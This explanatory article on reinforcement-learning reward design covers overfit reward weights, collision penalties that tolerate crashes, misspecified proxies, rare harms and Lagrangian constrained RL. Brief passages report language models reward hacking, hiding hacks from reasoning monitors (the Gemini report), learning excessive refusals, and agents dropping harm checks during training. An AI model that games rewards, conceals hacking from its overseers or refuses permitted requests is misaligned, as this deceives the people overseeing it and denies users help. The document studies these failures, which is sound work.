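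$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_{r_1, D_1}}[M(\tau)] > \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_{r_2, D_1}}[M(\tau)] \quad \text{and} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_{r_1, D}}[M(\tau)] < \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_{r_2, D}}[M(\tau)].$$

$M(\tau)$ is the task metric for episode $\tau$, and $\pi_{r,D}$ is the policy that training produces from reward $r$ in contexts $D$. In words, $r_1$ performs better than $r_2$ in the contexts where the designer tuned it, but worse on average elsewhere.

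Whether a reward counts as overfit depends on what $D$ includes. A company that ships one policy trained with one algorithm may not care how its reward works with other algorithms until it upgrades the algorithm. Researchers have a more immediate reason to worry, because they often compare algorithms on a reward that someone tuned with one of them. If they remove a component from that algorithm and its score drops, the component may have been useful, or the reward may have been tuned with the component in place.

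### 5,196 rewards for one small task

To find out how common overfitting is, Booth and colleagues used a gridworld called Hungry Thirsty, with food in one corner and water in another. The agent is hungry at every step unless it has just eaten, and it can eat only at the food and only when it isn't thirsty. It becomes thirsty with probability 0.1 at each step and stays thirsty until it drinks at the water. The task metric is the number of steps, out of 200, on which the agent isn't hungry.

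A reward for this task consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or fed with thirsty or not thirsty. The task metric corresponds to a reward of 1 whenever the agent is fed and 0 otherwise. Booth and colleagues chose each number from nine values between −1 and 1 and discarded the rewards that obviously favoured the wrong behaviour, which left 5,196. They trained ten Q-learning agents on each reward under different settings and ranked the rewards by how long the agents stayed fed over all of training.

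The rankings of rewards barely agreed across discount factors, so a reward that was good under one was not reliably good under another. Booth and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. Between discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8, tau was 0.07. Ignoring ties, this means that two rewards picked at random kept the same order about 53.5% of the time, compared with 50% for unrelated rankings. Tau was 0.04 between 0.99 and 0.5, and 0.12 between 0.8 and 0.5.

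Changing the discount factor changes the problem as well as the learner. An agent with a discount factor of 0.5 looks only about two steps ahead, in a grid where food and water can be many steps apart, so the same rewards are unlikely to suit it. The comparison between learning rates of 0.25 and 0.05, where the correlation was still only 0.11, is stronger evidence because the learning rate sets only the size of each update and doesn't affect which policy is best.

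Some of the disagreement must be noise, since each score was an average over ten agents and many rewards probably performed about equally well. But the largest differences were real. In 1,000 additional runs, a reward of 0.1 when the agent was fed and not thirsty, and −1 otherwise, kept agents fed for an average of about 94,000 training steps with a discount factor of 0.8 and about 13,000 with 0.99.

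Booth and colleagues also compared four algorithms: Q-learning, PPO, A2C and DDQN, a variant of DQN. Training neural networks on all 5,196 rewards would have taken too long, so they used 107 rewards that human experts had written. The reward rankings for PPO and A2C had a correlation of 0.25, and those for PPO and Q-learning 0.13. The correlations for the other four pairs were between −0.08 and −0.01. With only 107 rewards, a weak correlation can't be ruled out, but one strong enough to justify tuning a reward with one algorithm and using it with another can. For both PPO and A2C, the best of the 107 rewards was the plain task metric, so all the experts' additions made learning worse.

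The most extreme example shows why such comparisons need many runs. With one reward, DDQN agents stayed fed for 232,055 steps on average and A2C agents for 107. When Booth and colleagues repeated the test with 30 new agents for each algorithm, the averages were about 139,000 and 15,000. The gap was still large but had shrunk by almost half. Some shrinkage is expected when the largest of many noisy differences is tested again.

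### How experts write a reward for the wrong task

The 107 rewards came from a study of 30 people with experience in reinforcement learning, most of them doctoral students. Each had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and hyperparameters that would train the best agent for Hungry Thirsty. They received $40, with a $10 bonus for the ten best agents. All the available algorithms could learn from the task metric alone, yet 97% of participants added something to it.

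Booth and colleagues used exact planning to check whether the best policy under each submitted reward was also best under the task metric. Because the test involved no learning algorithm, a failure means that the reward describes the wrong task. The pass rate was 83% when food and water were in adjacent corners and 47% when they were in opposite corners, so 53% of the experts had written a reward that did not encode the task in every layout.

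One participant reasoned that being fed and not thirsty was best and so deserved a 1, that being hungry and thirsty was worst and deserved a −1, and that avoiding thirst mattered more than avoiding hunger:

| State | Task metric | Participant's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −1.0 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | 0.3 |
| Fed, thirsty | 1 | −0.35 |
| Fed, not thirsty | 1 | 1.0 |

Each number looks sensible by itself, but together they make drinking forever and never eating the best policy. An agent that keeps drinking earns 0.3 per step. Suppose it instead walks to food nine steps away, the longest distance in this participant's grid. If it arrives before it gets thirsty, it can eat for about ten steps on average, at 0.7 more per step than drinking, for a gain of 7. It then has to walk nine steps back while hungry and thirsty, at 1.3 less per step than drinking, for a loss of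 11.7. Even a successful trip therefore earns about 5 less than drinking would, and on about 61% of trips the agent becomes thirsty before it reaches the food.

Replacing the 0.3 with 0 would not fix this. A successful trip would gain 10 and lose 9, but the net gain of 1 would not make up for the trips on which the agent has to turn back. The agent has to walk back to the water to keep eating, and the harsh penalty for being hungry and thirsty punishes it for that walk. Another participant noticed this and realised that the penalty was too large.

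An invalid reward can also look correct in an easy test. One participant assigned 0.5 for being hungry but not thirsty, 1.0 for being fed and not thirsty, and −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty. Ten steps of eating then gain 5 compared with drinking. The walk back loses 1.65 if the food is three steps away and 4.95 if it is nine steps away, which leaves only 0.05 to make up for failed trips. Booth and colleagues confirmed that this reward was valid with food and water in adjacent corners and invalid with them in opposite corners.

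In the study, 83% of the experts used this approach of rating how good each state was, while about 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time. A rating shows which state is better. But the agent maximises a sum of rewards, so it also matters how long the agent can stay in each state and what it has to go through to reach a better one.

### How much the human study proves

Booth and colleagues report that 15 of 22 experts (68%) overfit their rewards. They included only experts who had tried more than one reward and submitted one that was valid in the easier layouts. They retrained agents on every reward these experts had tried, using DDQN, PPO and A2C with standard settings. An expert counted as having overfit if an abandoned reward beat the submitted one by at least 20,000 fed steps with at least one of the three algorithms.

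This test is looser than the formal definition. It doesn't check whether the submitted reward was better in the expert's own set-up, which is half of the definition, and it requires a loss with only one of three algorithms rather than on average. The margin of 20,000 steps over 5,000 episodes is only four steps out of 200 per episode. The scores were averages of ten runs, and the result in the earlier example changed by far more than 20,000 when Booth and colleagues repeated it, so some of the 15 cases may be due to chance.

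Others are clearly not. One expert tried a reward of (−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 1), with the states in the table's order, and then submitted (−5, 15, 5, 100). With DDQN, the first reward averaged 138,092 fed steps and the second averaged 1,031. The second is roughly 100 times the first, so its scale may have been the main problem.

The 53% figure doesn't depend on any of this, because it comes from exact planning. But it reflects one small gridworld, an hour's work and mostly student participants. Engineers on a real project have more time to watch the policy and correct the reward, but they also face harder tasks, often without an agreed metric for detecting a wrong reward. Booth and colleagues acknowledge that their method wouldn't work for such tasks. The study is good evidence that experts can easily make this mistake, but it doesn't measure how often deployed systems contain it.

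### Tuning the rewards of language models

Researchers tune reward weights for language models by hand in much the same way. *Distill Where the Student Goes* (2026), a paper on answering questions in one language from evidence in another, is a typical example. It started with equal weights on three rewards, then halved the weight on using the right language because that reward threatened to dominate early training.

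The effect of the chosen weight varies widely. *e1* (2025), which trains models to adjust how long they reason, tested two coefficients for a length penalty. With 0.0001, the user's effort setting had no effect on response length. With 0.001, the setting worked within a narrow range, but responses shrank to fewer than 2,000 tokens on every dataset. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) tested a different penalty that was less sensitive to its coefficient. A coefficient of 1.0 shortened responses but reduced performance. Lowering it improved performance at first and then made little difference. A designer could choose any value in that latter range and lose only some control over length.

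In *MiniOpt* (2026), a model that solves optimisation problems received a reward of 2 for a correct solution and penalties of 1.5 or 2 for different kinds of failure. Changing the penalties to 0 and 1 barely changed its accuracy, although it explored less during training. This is the clearest evidence that exact reward values sometimes don't matter.

The same reward term can also be useless for one model and essential for another. *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained two models to produce formal descriptions of business processes, with a penalty of 1 for invalid output. The penalty had no effect on a version of Llama that already produced valid output reliably. Without the penalty, Qwen 2.5 14B settled on a template, and nearly all its outputs received the same syntax score. A team that tuned its reward on Llama would have had good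 reason to remove the penalty, and would then have had trouble with Qwen.

Manual tuning also depends on weight changes moving behaviour in the expected direction. In the length experiments by Liu and colleagues, lowering the weight from 0.75 to 0.5 did not consistently make overlong responses more common.

### Testing a reward in more than one setting

Like Knox and colleagues, Booth and colleagues recommend keeping the reward that defines the task separate from the training reward, which designers can then tune like any other hyperparameter. Researchers could tune the training reward for each algorithm and compare the results on the fixed task reward. Dierkes and colleagues recommend tuning weights and hyperparameters together, which in their experiments took little more computation than tuning either alone.

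Neither approach produces weights that work everywhere, and evidence on hyperparameters suggests that such weights may not exist. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) found that performance usually depends on a few hyperparameters. For one algorithm with 12 hyperparameters, the three most important accounted for a median of 74.5% of the total sensitivity. The learning rate mattered most for every algorithm in Atari games, but in continuous-control tasks, which include most robotics, the important hyperparameters differed between environments. The settings that matter most for one robot may therefore not be the ones that matter most for another.

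A designer can check for overfitting before relying on a reward. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) evaluated its rewards by training agents with three algorithms and a range of learning and exploration rates. This check is quick in a gridworld, but for a robot that takes five days to train, testing one set of weights with three algorithms and three random seeds would take 45 days on one machine.

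## How badly set weights produce unsafe behaviour

Four kinds of mistake in the reward can make a delivery robot dangerous. If the collision penalty is too low, the robot will knock into people whenever that saves enough time. If the penalty is too high, the robot may stay at its charging station, which can do harm when the parcel contains medicine. The reward can also lack a term. Without a penalty for brushing past people, the robot has no incentive to keep its distance, just as an assistive robot may press too hard on a patient if its reward leaves out force. Finally, a term can measure the wrong thing. For example, if only the front bumper registers collisions, the robot can reverse into people without penalty.

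A designer who sees the robot hit someone will probably raise the collision weight. This helps if the weight was too low, but not if the reward is missing a term. With the faulty bumper, it makes reversing even more attractive.

### Rewards that favour a crash over staying parked

Knox and colleagues devised a simple test for collision penalties that are too low. They compared a drive that goes well until the car crashes halfway to its destination with one in which the car never leaves its parking space. Almost anyone would rather the car stayed parked. Nine of the ten driving papers they studied in detail allowed the comparison (in the tenth, cars apparently could not collide), and in seven of those nine, the drive that crashed earned a higher return than staying parked.

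These are their estimates for four of the rewards, without discounting:

| Task | Crash halfway | Stay parked | Arrive safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town driving in the CARLA simulator | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Crossing a roundabout | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Town driving with a separate motion planner | 174.8 | −3,711.2 | 549.6 |
| Turning at an intersection | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |

On the roundabout, the car earned a reward of about 4.9 per step at ten steps per second. The penalty for a crash was 10, plus 1 for leaving the lane, so less than a quarter of a second of driving offset both. In the CARLA reward, as Knox and colleagues describe it, the penalty was 0.00002 for total damage to the car and 2 for leaving the lane, while every metre of progress earned 1.

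A safe arrival earned the most reward in all nine papers, so a policy that could always arrive safely would gain nothing by crashing. A crash also ends the episode, so the car loses the reward it would have earned on the rest of the trip. Crashing halfway round the roundabout earns 623.5 less than arriving, of which 612.5 is lost driving reward and 11 is the crash penalty. Close to the exit, only the penalty remains. The car therefore has the least to lose by crashing when it has little reward left to earn, or when it has no safe way to finish. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) describes an example of the second case. If an obstacle blocks the road, a car that loses reward while it waits may end up with more reward by driving into the obstacle.

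Two of the seven results are weaker than the others. One concerns a reward function from a racing game, where Knox and colleagues agree that real-world safety standards should not apply. The other concerns the paper with the motion planner, whose reward function penalizes a parked car for missing its target speed. Knox and colleagues assume that the target stays at 60 km/h for six minutes, but the agent sets the target itself. If it could lower the target almost to zero, the reward for keeping clear of other vehicles would bring the parked car's return to about 2,300, which is more than the return for a safe arrival. The reward function may therefore have encouraged the car to do nothing. In the remaining five papers, crashing scores higher than staying parked by hundreds of points or more, so modest changes to the assumptions would not change the result.

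### The crash rate that a reward accepts

The two rewards that passed this test can still make very dangerous driving worthwhile. To find out how dangerous, Knox and colleagues calculated the point at which driving and staying parked have the same expected return. If the car arrives safely with probability $p$ and otherwise crashes halfway, that point satisfies

$$G_{\text{parked}} = p\,G_{\text{arrive}} + (1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}},$$

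where each $G$ is a return. Solving for $p$ gives

$$p = \frac{G_{\text{parked}} - G_{\text{crash}}}{G_{\text{arrive}} - G_{\text{crash}}}.$$

The intersection task is a convenient example because its reward has only three terms. The car loses 0.01 at every step of 0.2 seconds, loses 10 for a collision and gains 1 for getting across. A safe crossing takes about four seconds, or 20 steps, and earns $1 - 0.2 = 0.8$. A crash halfway earns $-0.1 - 10 = -10.1$. A car that stays put until the 20-second time limit loses 0.01 on each of 100 steps and ends with −1. The break-even probability is therefore

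$$p = \frac{-1 + 10.1}{0.8 + 10.1} = \frac{9.1}{10.9} \approx 0.835.$$

Driving is worth more than staying parked as long as the car crashes on fewer than 16.5% of its attempts, or about one in six.

At that rate the car completes $p/(1-p) \approx 5.06$ crossings for every crash, plus half of the one in which it crashes. The crossing is about 20 metres long, so the car travels $5.56 \times 20 \approx 110$ metres per collision. The strictest of the nine rewards, from a paper on driving through crowds, required about one kilometre per collision. Knox and colleagues estimate that this reward would still favour driving over staying parked for a driver who crashed 2,000 times as often as a drunk American aged 16 or 17. None of the nine required safer driving than the drunk teenager's, and seven set no limit on crashes, because under them even a certain crash scores higher than staying parked.

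The teenager's crash rate is a rough estimate. Knox and colleagues took police-reported collisions for the age group and multiplied the risk by 37 to allow for alcohol. The rate also covers all kinds of road, while intersections and crowds are unusually risky places to drive. But an error of 2,000 times would be hard to explain by these approximations.

The crash rate an agent accepts also depends on settings that look unrelated to safety. In the intersection paper's harder scenarios, where obstacles hide the traffic, the time limit was 60 seconds, so a car that stays parked loses 3 instead of 1. If a crossing still takes four seconds, driving becomes worthwhile at any crash rate below 35%, even though the collision penalty is the same.

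With the shorter time limit and a collision penalty of $P$, the highest crash rate at which driving beats parking is $1.8/(P + 0.9)$:

| Collision penalty | Highest crash rate | Distance per collision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 11 m |
| 10 | 17% | 110 m |
| 100 | 1.8% | 1.1 km |
| 1,000 | 0.18% | 11 km |
| 180,000 | 0.001% | 2,000 km |

The last row corresponds roughly to the drunk teenager. The published penalty of 10 would have to be 18,000 times larger to reach even that standard, and few designers adjusting a weight by trial and error would try a value that large.

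### Penalties heavy enough to stop the car

Researchers have a good reason to choose small crash penalties, because large ones can teach an untrained car to stay parked, where it gains no driving experience. Under the intersection reward, a car that crashes on half its attempts expects $0.5 \times 0.8 - 0.5 \times 10.1 = -4.65$ from driving and −1 from staying put. The penalty of 10 is too harsh for this car, although it is far too lenient for a trained one. With a penalty of 1, driving would be worth −0.15 and the untrained car would keep practising.

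Knox and colleagues propose raising the collision weight gradually to its true value, which leaves the best policy unchanged. In the intersection task, the penalty could rise from 1 to 10 once the car crashes on clearly fewer than one in six attempts, and to 100 once the crash rate is well below 1.8%. Starting with a better policy, such as one that already drives reasonably well, would also avoid the problem.

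The paper proposed this without testing it, and left it to later research to show that cars can learn under rewards that pass its tests. Timing the increase in the penalty could be difficult, because if it rises to 100 while the car still crashes on 5% of its attempts, parking becomes the better choice again. The guarantee about the best policy doesn't ensure that a car that has stopped driving will start again.

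The driving reward in *Enhance Sample Efficiency and Robustness of End-to-end Urban Autonomous Driving* (2022) came close to making one penalty too large and another too small. The car lost 1 at each step on which it was more than two metres from its route. The paper warns against a much larger penalty, because the car then tends to wait for the episode to run out. A collision subtracted 200, but each step added the car's speed in metres per second. At 8 m/s, 25 steps of driving offset a collision, ignoring discounting and the smaller terms. A designer who knew only that the car sometimes stayed still might have lowered all the penalties, including the collision penalty, which was already too small.

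Rewarding safety directly can also keep a car parked. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025), which covers work in the CARLA simulator, lists among the reward terms in use a small bonus for each step without a collision, which a parked car also receives. Adding 0.03 per step to the intersection reward would make waiting until the time limit worth 2 and a safe crossing worth 1.4.

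A badly designed reward can teach a language model to refuse too often. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), one reward for answering safety-related questions about images scored only the structure of the output and strongly favoured refusals, so the model learned to refuse excessively. A second version added a comparison with reference answers, which removed the main shortcut. Because the original reward had no term for correctness, a smaller refusal bonus would have addressed the excessive refusals but not their cause.

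### Missing terms and wrong measures

A 2024 review by Abouelazm and colleagues sorts the terms in driving rewards by purpose and lists nine papers whose rewards omit passenger comfort. A car trained on such a reward can accelerate and swerve violently without penalty, provided that it makes progress and hits nothing. But adding a comfort term can discourage actions needed for safety. Two papers penalized hard braking, which is uncomfortable but sometimes prevents an accident.

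Several reward measures capture only part of what the designer wants. In many papers, the reward function subtracts the same amount for every collision, so scraping a barrier at walking pace is penalised as heavily as hitting a pedestrian at speed. One alternative multiplies the penalty by $v^2 + 0.5$, where $v$ is the car's speed in metres per second. The penalty for a collision at 10 m/s is then about 22 times the penalty at 2 m/s. Many papers also reward speed or distance travelled as a measure of progress, so a car can earn reward while driving away from its destination.

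Even the share of the route completed can be misleading. Knox and colleagues imagine one taxi service that always drops passengers off halfway and another that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before they start. Both average 50% progress, so no weight on progress can favour one over the other. Yet anyone commuting to work would choose the second, because a cancelled taxi leaves them at home instead of stranded.

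Overlapping terms cause a subtler error. Suppose a reward contains one penalty for collisions and another for repair costs. Damage to the car then counts twice, while harm to a pedestrian counts once. The overall balance can therefore be wrong even if the designer chose a sensible weight for each term.

Measurement matters just as much for language models that act as agents. *HealthCraft* (2026), a training environment for emergency medicine, has rules such as not ordering blood thinners for a particular patient. Checking the wording of an agent's answer would be an unreliable test, since text-pattern checks alone had a false-positive rate of 75% in an earlier system. Where possible, *HealthCraft* instead checks a log of the orders the agent placed.

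Training that acts on a model's written reasoning can hide reward hacking without reducing it. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), analysed a small training run of this kind that was not part of any production model. Terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent, but signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%, and the share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

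Designers can look for some of these errors before training. The calculations by Knox and colleagues can be done by hand. *Model Checking for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2024) automates a related check. It represents the reward as a set of states with rules for moving between them, and a program searches for any sequence of events in which other rewards make up for a safety penalty. Any sequence it finds shows the designer exactly how the penalty fails. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* compares a reward's ranking of outcomes with a person's ranking, though the comparison can mislead if the person's stated preferences don't reflect what they want.

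Checking a reward function by comparing two outcomes works only if someone thinks of the right comparison. Comparing a crash with staying parked exposes a weak collision penalty, but to find out that a reward ignores comfort, the designer would have to compare a smooth ride with a rough one.

### Larger policies and sudden failures

Whether a flawed reward does damage also depends on how capable the policy is. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) built nine flawed proxy rewards in four simulated environments: road traffic, pandemic policy, insulin dosing for a diabetic patient and the Atari game Riverraid. They trained policies on each proxy and scored them on a separate reward, treated as the true one. They varied capability mainly through the size of the neural networks, which they changed by a factor of 100 to 10,000 depending on the environment.

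In five of the nine cases, larger networks did worse on the true reward. In four of those five, the drop was sudden and coincided with a change in the policy's behaviour.

In one traffic task, the policy controlled cars joining a highway from a ramp. The true reward favoured short journeys for everyone, and the proxy favoured a high average speed. Policies with small networks merged, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Policies with larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp and left them there. This raised the average speed because far more cars were on the highway than on the ramp. For example, 19 cars at 30 m/s and one standing still average 28.5 m/s, which is higher than the average if all 20 drive at 28 m/s. Journey times got much worse because some cars never arrived.

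Pan and colleagues describe a policy's capability as the range of behaviours that training can effectively search. A small network may find only ordinary driving, in which higher speeds mean shorter journeys. With a wider range to search, training is more likely to find behaviours that raise speed without shortening journeys. A reward that worked well for one policy may therefore fail when the designer moves to a larger network, even with the same weights.

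Pan and colleagues sorted their nine proxies into three types. A misweighted proxy has the right terms in the wrong proportions. A second type uses a different measure of the same aim, such as speed instead of journey time. A third type is too narrow in scope, for example because it measures speed only near the merge.

| Type of error | Proxies | True reward fell |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong weights | 4 | 1 |
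| Wrong measure | 4 | 3 |
| Too narrow a scope | 1 | 1 |

Wrong weights look fairly harmless in this table, perhaps because many of them still lead to the right behaviour. Changing a weight affects the best policy only when the weight crosses a break-even point. A wrong measure, however, can reward behaviour that no weighting of the right terms would favour, such as leaving a car on the ramp.

However, the count depends on how Pan and colleagues increased capability. One of the three apparently harmless misweightings was in Riverraid, where the proxy gave too little weight to smooth movement. When they trained the agent for longer, the true reward rose and then fell while the proxy kept improving. Counting this case would make two of the four misweightings harmful. Another of the three may also have been harmful. For a test of ways to detect bad policies, one of the researchers judged 7 of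 10 policies problematic in one misweighted traffic task and 9 of 12 in the other, but the table shows performance falling in only one of these tasks. These judgements compared each policy with others in the same task, so they do not prove that performance fell as the networks grew.

The category of wrong measures also includes a case that is really a missing term. In this case, one of the category's four, the reward for a pandemic policy ignored political cost. Policies with larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, before hospitals showed signs of strain. This kept both infections and average restrictions low, but Pan and colleagues argue that the public might not have accepted such early restrictions. Without this case, wrong measures caused a fall in two cases out of three.

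In the diabetes task, the proxy reward measured health risk, and the true reward measured cost to a patient with little money. Policies with larger networks reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues priced insulin at $0.32 a unit and an emergency visit at $1,350, so one visit costs as much as about 4,200 units of insulin. The extra insulin cost more than the visits it prevented. A patient with good insurance would probably still choose the larger network's treatment.

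The experiment tested only nine proxies, all designed by the researchers, so it can't show how often misweighting causes harm in practice. The researchers also chose how wrong each weight would be, and a penalty set to a thousandth of its proper value would presumably do more damage than one set to half. The experiment is more useful for showing that a flawed reward can appear sound until the policy improves.

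Two obvious ways of getting advance warning did not work well. The first was to check that the proxy and the true reward rise and fall together. They usually did, even for policies that had learned to exploit the proxy, and the correlation was negative only in the traffic task that used average speed. The second was to compare a new policy's actions with those of a smaller, trusted one. Pan and colleagues tried three detectors of this kind on five tasks, and each scored below 60% on at least one task, compared with 50% for guessing.

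### Accidents too rare to learn from

Even a well-chosen penalty teaches an agent little about harm it seldom causes. Suppose the delivery robot injures someone once in 10,000 trips, and the algorithm updates the policy after every 100 trips. The chance that a batch contains an injury is

$$1 - (1 - 0.0001)^{100} \approx 1\%.$$

About 99 out of 100 updates therefore use data in which no injury occurred. A change in behaviour that makes the robot slightly faster but doubles the injury rate will look like an improvement in nearly every batch.

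A larger penalty does not solve this. If an injury carries a penalty $P$ and happens with probability $q$, the average penalty per trip is $Pq$ and its standard deviation is $P\sqrt{q(1-q)}$. The ratio of the average to the standard deviation is about $\sqrt{q}$, or 1 to 100 here, whatever the value of $P$. A larger penalty stands out more against the noise in the other reward terms, but the noise in the penalty itself grows in proportion. To estimate the injury rate to within about 10%, the designer would need around a million trips.

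GRPO adds another limit because it divides advantages by the standard deviation of rewards within each group. In a group of 16 responses, no advantage can fall below $-\sqrt{15}$, or about −3.9. If one response is catastrophic and the other 15 earn similar rewards, its advantage will be close to −3.9 whether the penalty is 100 or 100,000, which is about what any other isolated failure would receive.

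The same rarity makes it hard to confirm that a trained policy is safe. A robot that injures someone on one in 10,000 trips has about a 5% chance of completing 30,000 trips without an injury. A designer who wants 95% confidence that the injury rate is lower would therefore need at least 30,000 trips with no injuries.

*TAP* (2026) found that ordinary training can make agents less safe when harmful episodes carry little weight in the training objective. Its agents could carry out a user's request directly or check first for possible harm. In most episodes, acting directly was harmless and took fewer steps, so it earned a higher reward. In around 10% of episodes it could cause damage, which checking almost always prevented. Harmful episodes carried only 2% to 10% of the weight in the objective. The agent had acted directly in all of them, yet acting directly still had the higher average reward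 on all three benchmarks. Before training, the agents sometimes checked for harm, but they did so less and less as they were trained with GRPO.

An agent can learn unsafe behaviour when harm is rare and its penalty is too small. If acting directly saves steps worth 1 point but causes harm 10% of the time, it has the higher expected reward whenever the harm penalty is below 10 points. More data would only help the algorithm learn the unsafe behaviour more reliably. The designer would have to raise the penalty, and training would still need to include enough harmful episodes for the change to have an effect.

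Abouelazm and colleagues recommend pairing the collision penalty with a dense term for risk. Time to collision is a common choice. A robot four metres from a person and closing at one metre per second has a time to collision of four seconds. If the dense penalty starts at two seconds, the robot can learn from close approaches, which may happen on every trip, instead of only from injuries. But the term adds another proxy and another weight for the designer to set. If the weight is too high, the robot may refuse to enter a busy corridor.

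*HealthCraft* uses a safety gate so that good work elsewhere in a case cannot make up for a dangerous order. It leaves weights out of the reward because they would bring back this trade-off. But the gate's signal is as sparse as a penalty's. If an agent places a dangerous order once in 10,000 cases, about 99% of 100-case batches will not trigger the gate.

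## Replacing weights with constraints

With a weighted reward, the designer of the delivery robot chooses the penalty for collisions and finds out after training how often the robot collides. In constrained reinforcement learning, the designer instead specifies how many collisions per trip are acceptable, and the algorithm searches for a penalty that keeps the robot within that limit.

### A limit of one collision in 20 trips

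The standard formulation is the constrained Markov decision process. (A Markov decision process is the usual mathematical model of a reinforcement learning task, made up of states, actions, rewards and the probabilities of moving from one state to another.) It keeps one reward to maximise and adds costs, each with a constraint threshold $d_k$:

$$\max_\pi J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_{C_k}(\pi) \le d_k, \quad k = 1, \dots, K.$$

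$J_R$ is the expected return and $J_{C_k}$ is the expected total of cost $k$ over an episode.

Without a collision penalty, the robot's fast route in the earlier example returns 8 and causes 0.1 collisions per trip, while the slow route returns 5 and causes none. If the robot takes the fast route on a share $q$ of its trips, its expected return is $5 + 3q$ and it has $0.1q$ collisions per trip. If the designer allows at most 0.05 collisions per trip, $q$ can be at most 0.5, so the best policy takes each route half the time and has an expected return of 6.5.

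The Lagrangian turns this problem into a single number by charging for each violation at a price $\lambda_k \ge 0$, the Lagrange multiplier:

$$L(\pi, \lambda) = J_R(\pi) - \sum_k \lambda_k \big(J_{C_k}(\pi) - d_k\big).$$

If a policy breaks a limit, the bracket is positive, and a large enough multiplier makes $L$ arbitrarily low. If the policy stays within every limit, the lowest possible value of $L$ is the return, at $\lambda = 0$. Minimising $L$ over multipliers and then maximising the result over policies is therefore equivalent to solving the constrained problem.

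The algorithm alternates between two steps. For fixed multipliers, the terms $\lambda_k d_k$ don't depend on the policy, so it can train on the ordinary weighted reward $r - \sum_k \lambda_k c_k$, where $c_k$ is the cost at each step. It then moves each multiplier in the direction that lowers $L$. The slope of $L$ in $\lambda_k$ is $-(J_{C_k} - d_k)$, which gives the update

$$\lambda_k \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda_k + \eta\,(J_{C_k} - d_k)\big)$$

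with step size $\eta$. The multiplier rises while the robot collides too often and falls while it collides less than the limit allows. It is a reward weight that feedback sets instead of a person.

### The right weight is not enough

For the robot, the Lagrangian is

$$L = 5 + 0.05\lambda + (3 - 0.1\lambda)\,q.$$

Below $\lambda = 30$, the best policy always takes the fast route and breaks the limit. Above 30, it always takes the slow route and gives up 1.5 points of return that the limit would have allowed. At exactly 30, the break-even penalty from before, every value of $q$ scores 6.5, so no fixed weight makes the half-and-half policy the only best choice.

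The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) explains this with rock-paper-scissors. Against someone who plays each option a third of the time, every strategy breaks even, but only the uniform strategy leaves the opponent no way to profit by changing theirs. Similarly, every mixture of routes is optimal at a multiplier of 30, but only the half-and-half mixture leaves the multiplier unchanged. A task with a single reward always has an optimal policy that does not randomise, so an algorithm given the perfect weight could return the fast route as an optimal policy.

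According to the post, randomising a policy raises problems of accountability and explanation, for instance in autonomous driving. If someone hit by the delivery robot asked why it did not take the safe corridor, the answer would be that the choice was random. But banning randomisation can greatly reduce return, and checking whether any non-random policy meets the limits is NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm does it efficiently for every large problem.

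*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) describes a task in which an agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible in a place between them. Random movement solves this easily, but no fixed weighting of the rewards guarantees a solution, because if the weights make a region worth staying in, the agent can stay there forever.

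This indifference is also why multipliers oscillate. With $\eta = 20$, each update on the fast route raises the robot's multiplier by 1 and each update on the slow route lowers it by 1. Starting from zero, the multiplier reaches 30 after 30 updates. If the network needs another ten updates to change routes, the multiplier climbs to 40, then falls to 20 before the robot switches back. From then on it swings between 20 and 40. Over a full swing, the robot averages the permitted 0.05 collisions per trip, but it spends half of that time at 0.1, and the policy the designer saves depends on when training stops.

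Calvo-Fullana and colleagues accept the oscillation and use it. Their policy takes the multiplier as an input, and the multiplier keeps updating after deployment, so the robot would alternate between the routes. They prove that if the policy is optimal for every multiplier it receives, the long-run averages meet the limits and the return is close to the best possible. Because the limits are met only on average over the long run, the method suits a robot that works in one building for years but not a system that must meet the limit over a single afternoon.

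### Damping the swings

Most researchers have tried to stop the oscillation instead. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), from 2017, restricts each policy update so that the limits should hold throughout training. On the 2019 benchmark Safety Gym, simple Lagrangian methods were competitive with other safe reinforcement learning algorithms, and they became the usual choice.

A year later, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel borrowed a remedy from control engineering in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*. They observed that the ordinary multiplier depends on the accumulated sum of past violations. Their version adds a term for the current violation and another for how fast the cost is rising:

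$$\lambda = \max\Big(0,\; K_P\,(J_C - d) + K_I \sum (J_C - d) + K_D\,\Delta J_C\Big).$$

In the robot example, the benefit of taking the fast route slightly more often is $3 - 0.1\lambda$. With the ordinary update, $\lambda$ depends only on past violations, so it is usually still too high or too low when the robot reaches the right mixture, and the mixture keeps shifting. Adding the current violation changes the benefit to $3 - 0.1\lambda - 0.01K_P(q - 0.5)$, where $\lambda$ is now the accumulated part of the multiplier. The last term pulls $q$ towards one half and damps the oscillation.

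*ReLOAD* (2023) aims to make the final policy converge, not just the average over training, although its proof does not cover neural networks. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) uses a controller that estimates disturbances and compensates for them, and it includes the ordinary and PID updates as special cases. Both kinds of damping add settings to tune.

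### Limits as frequencies

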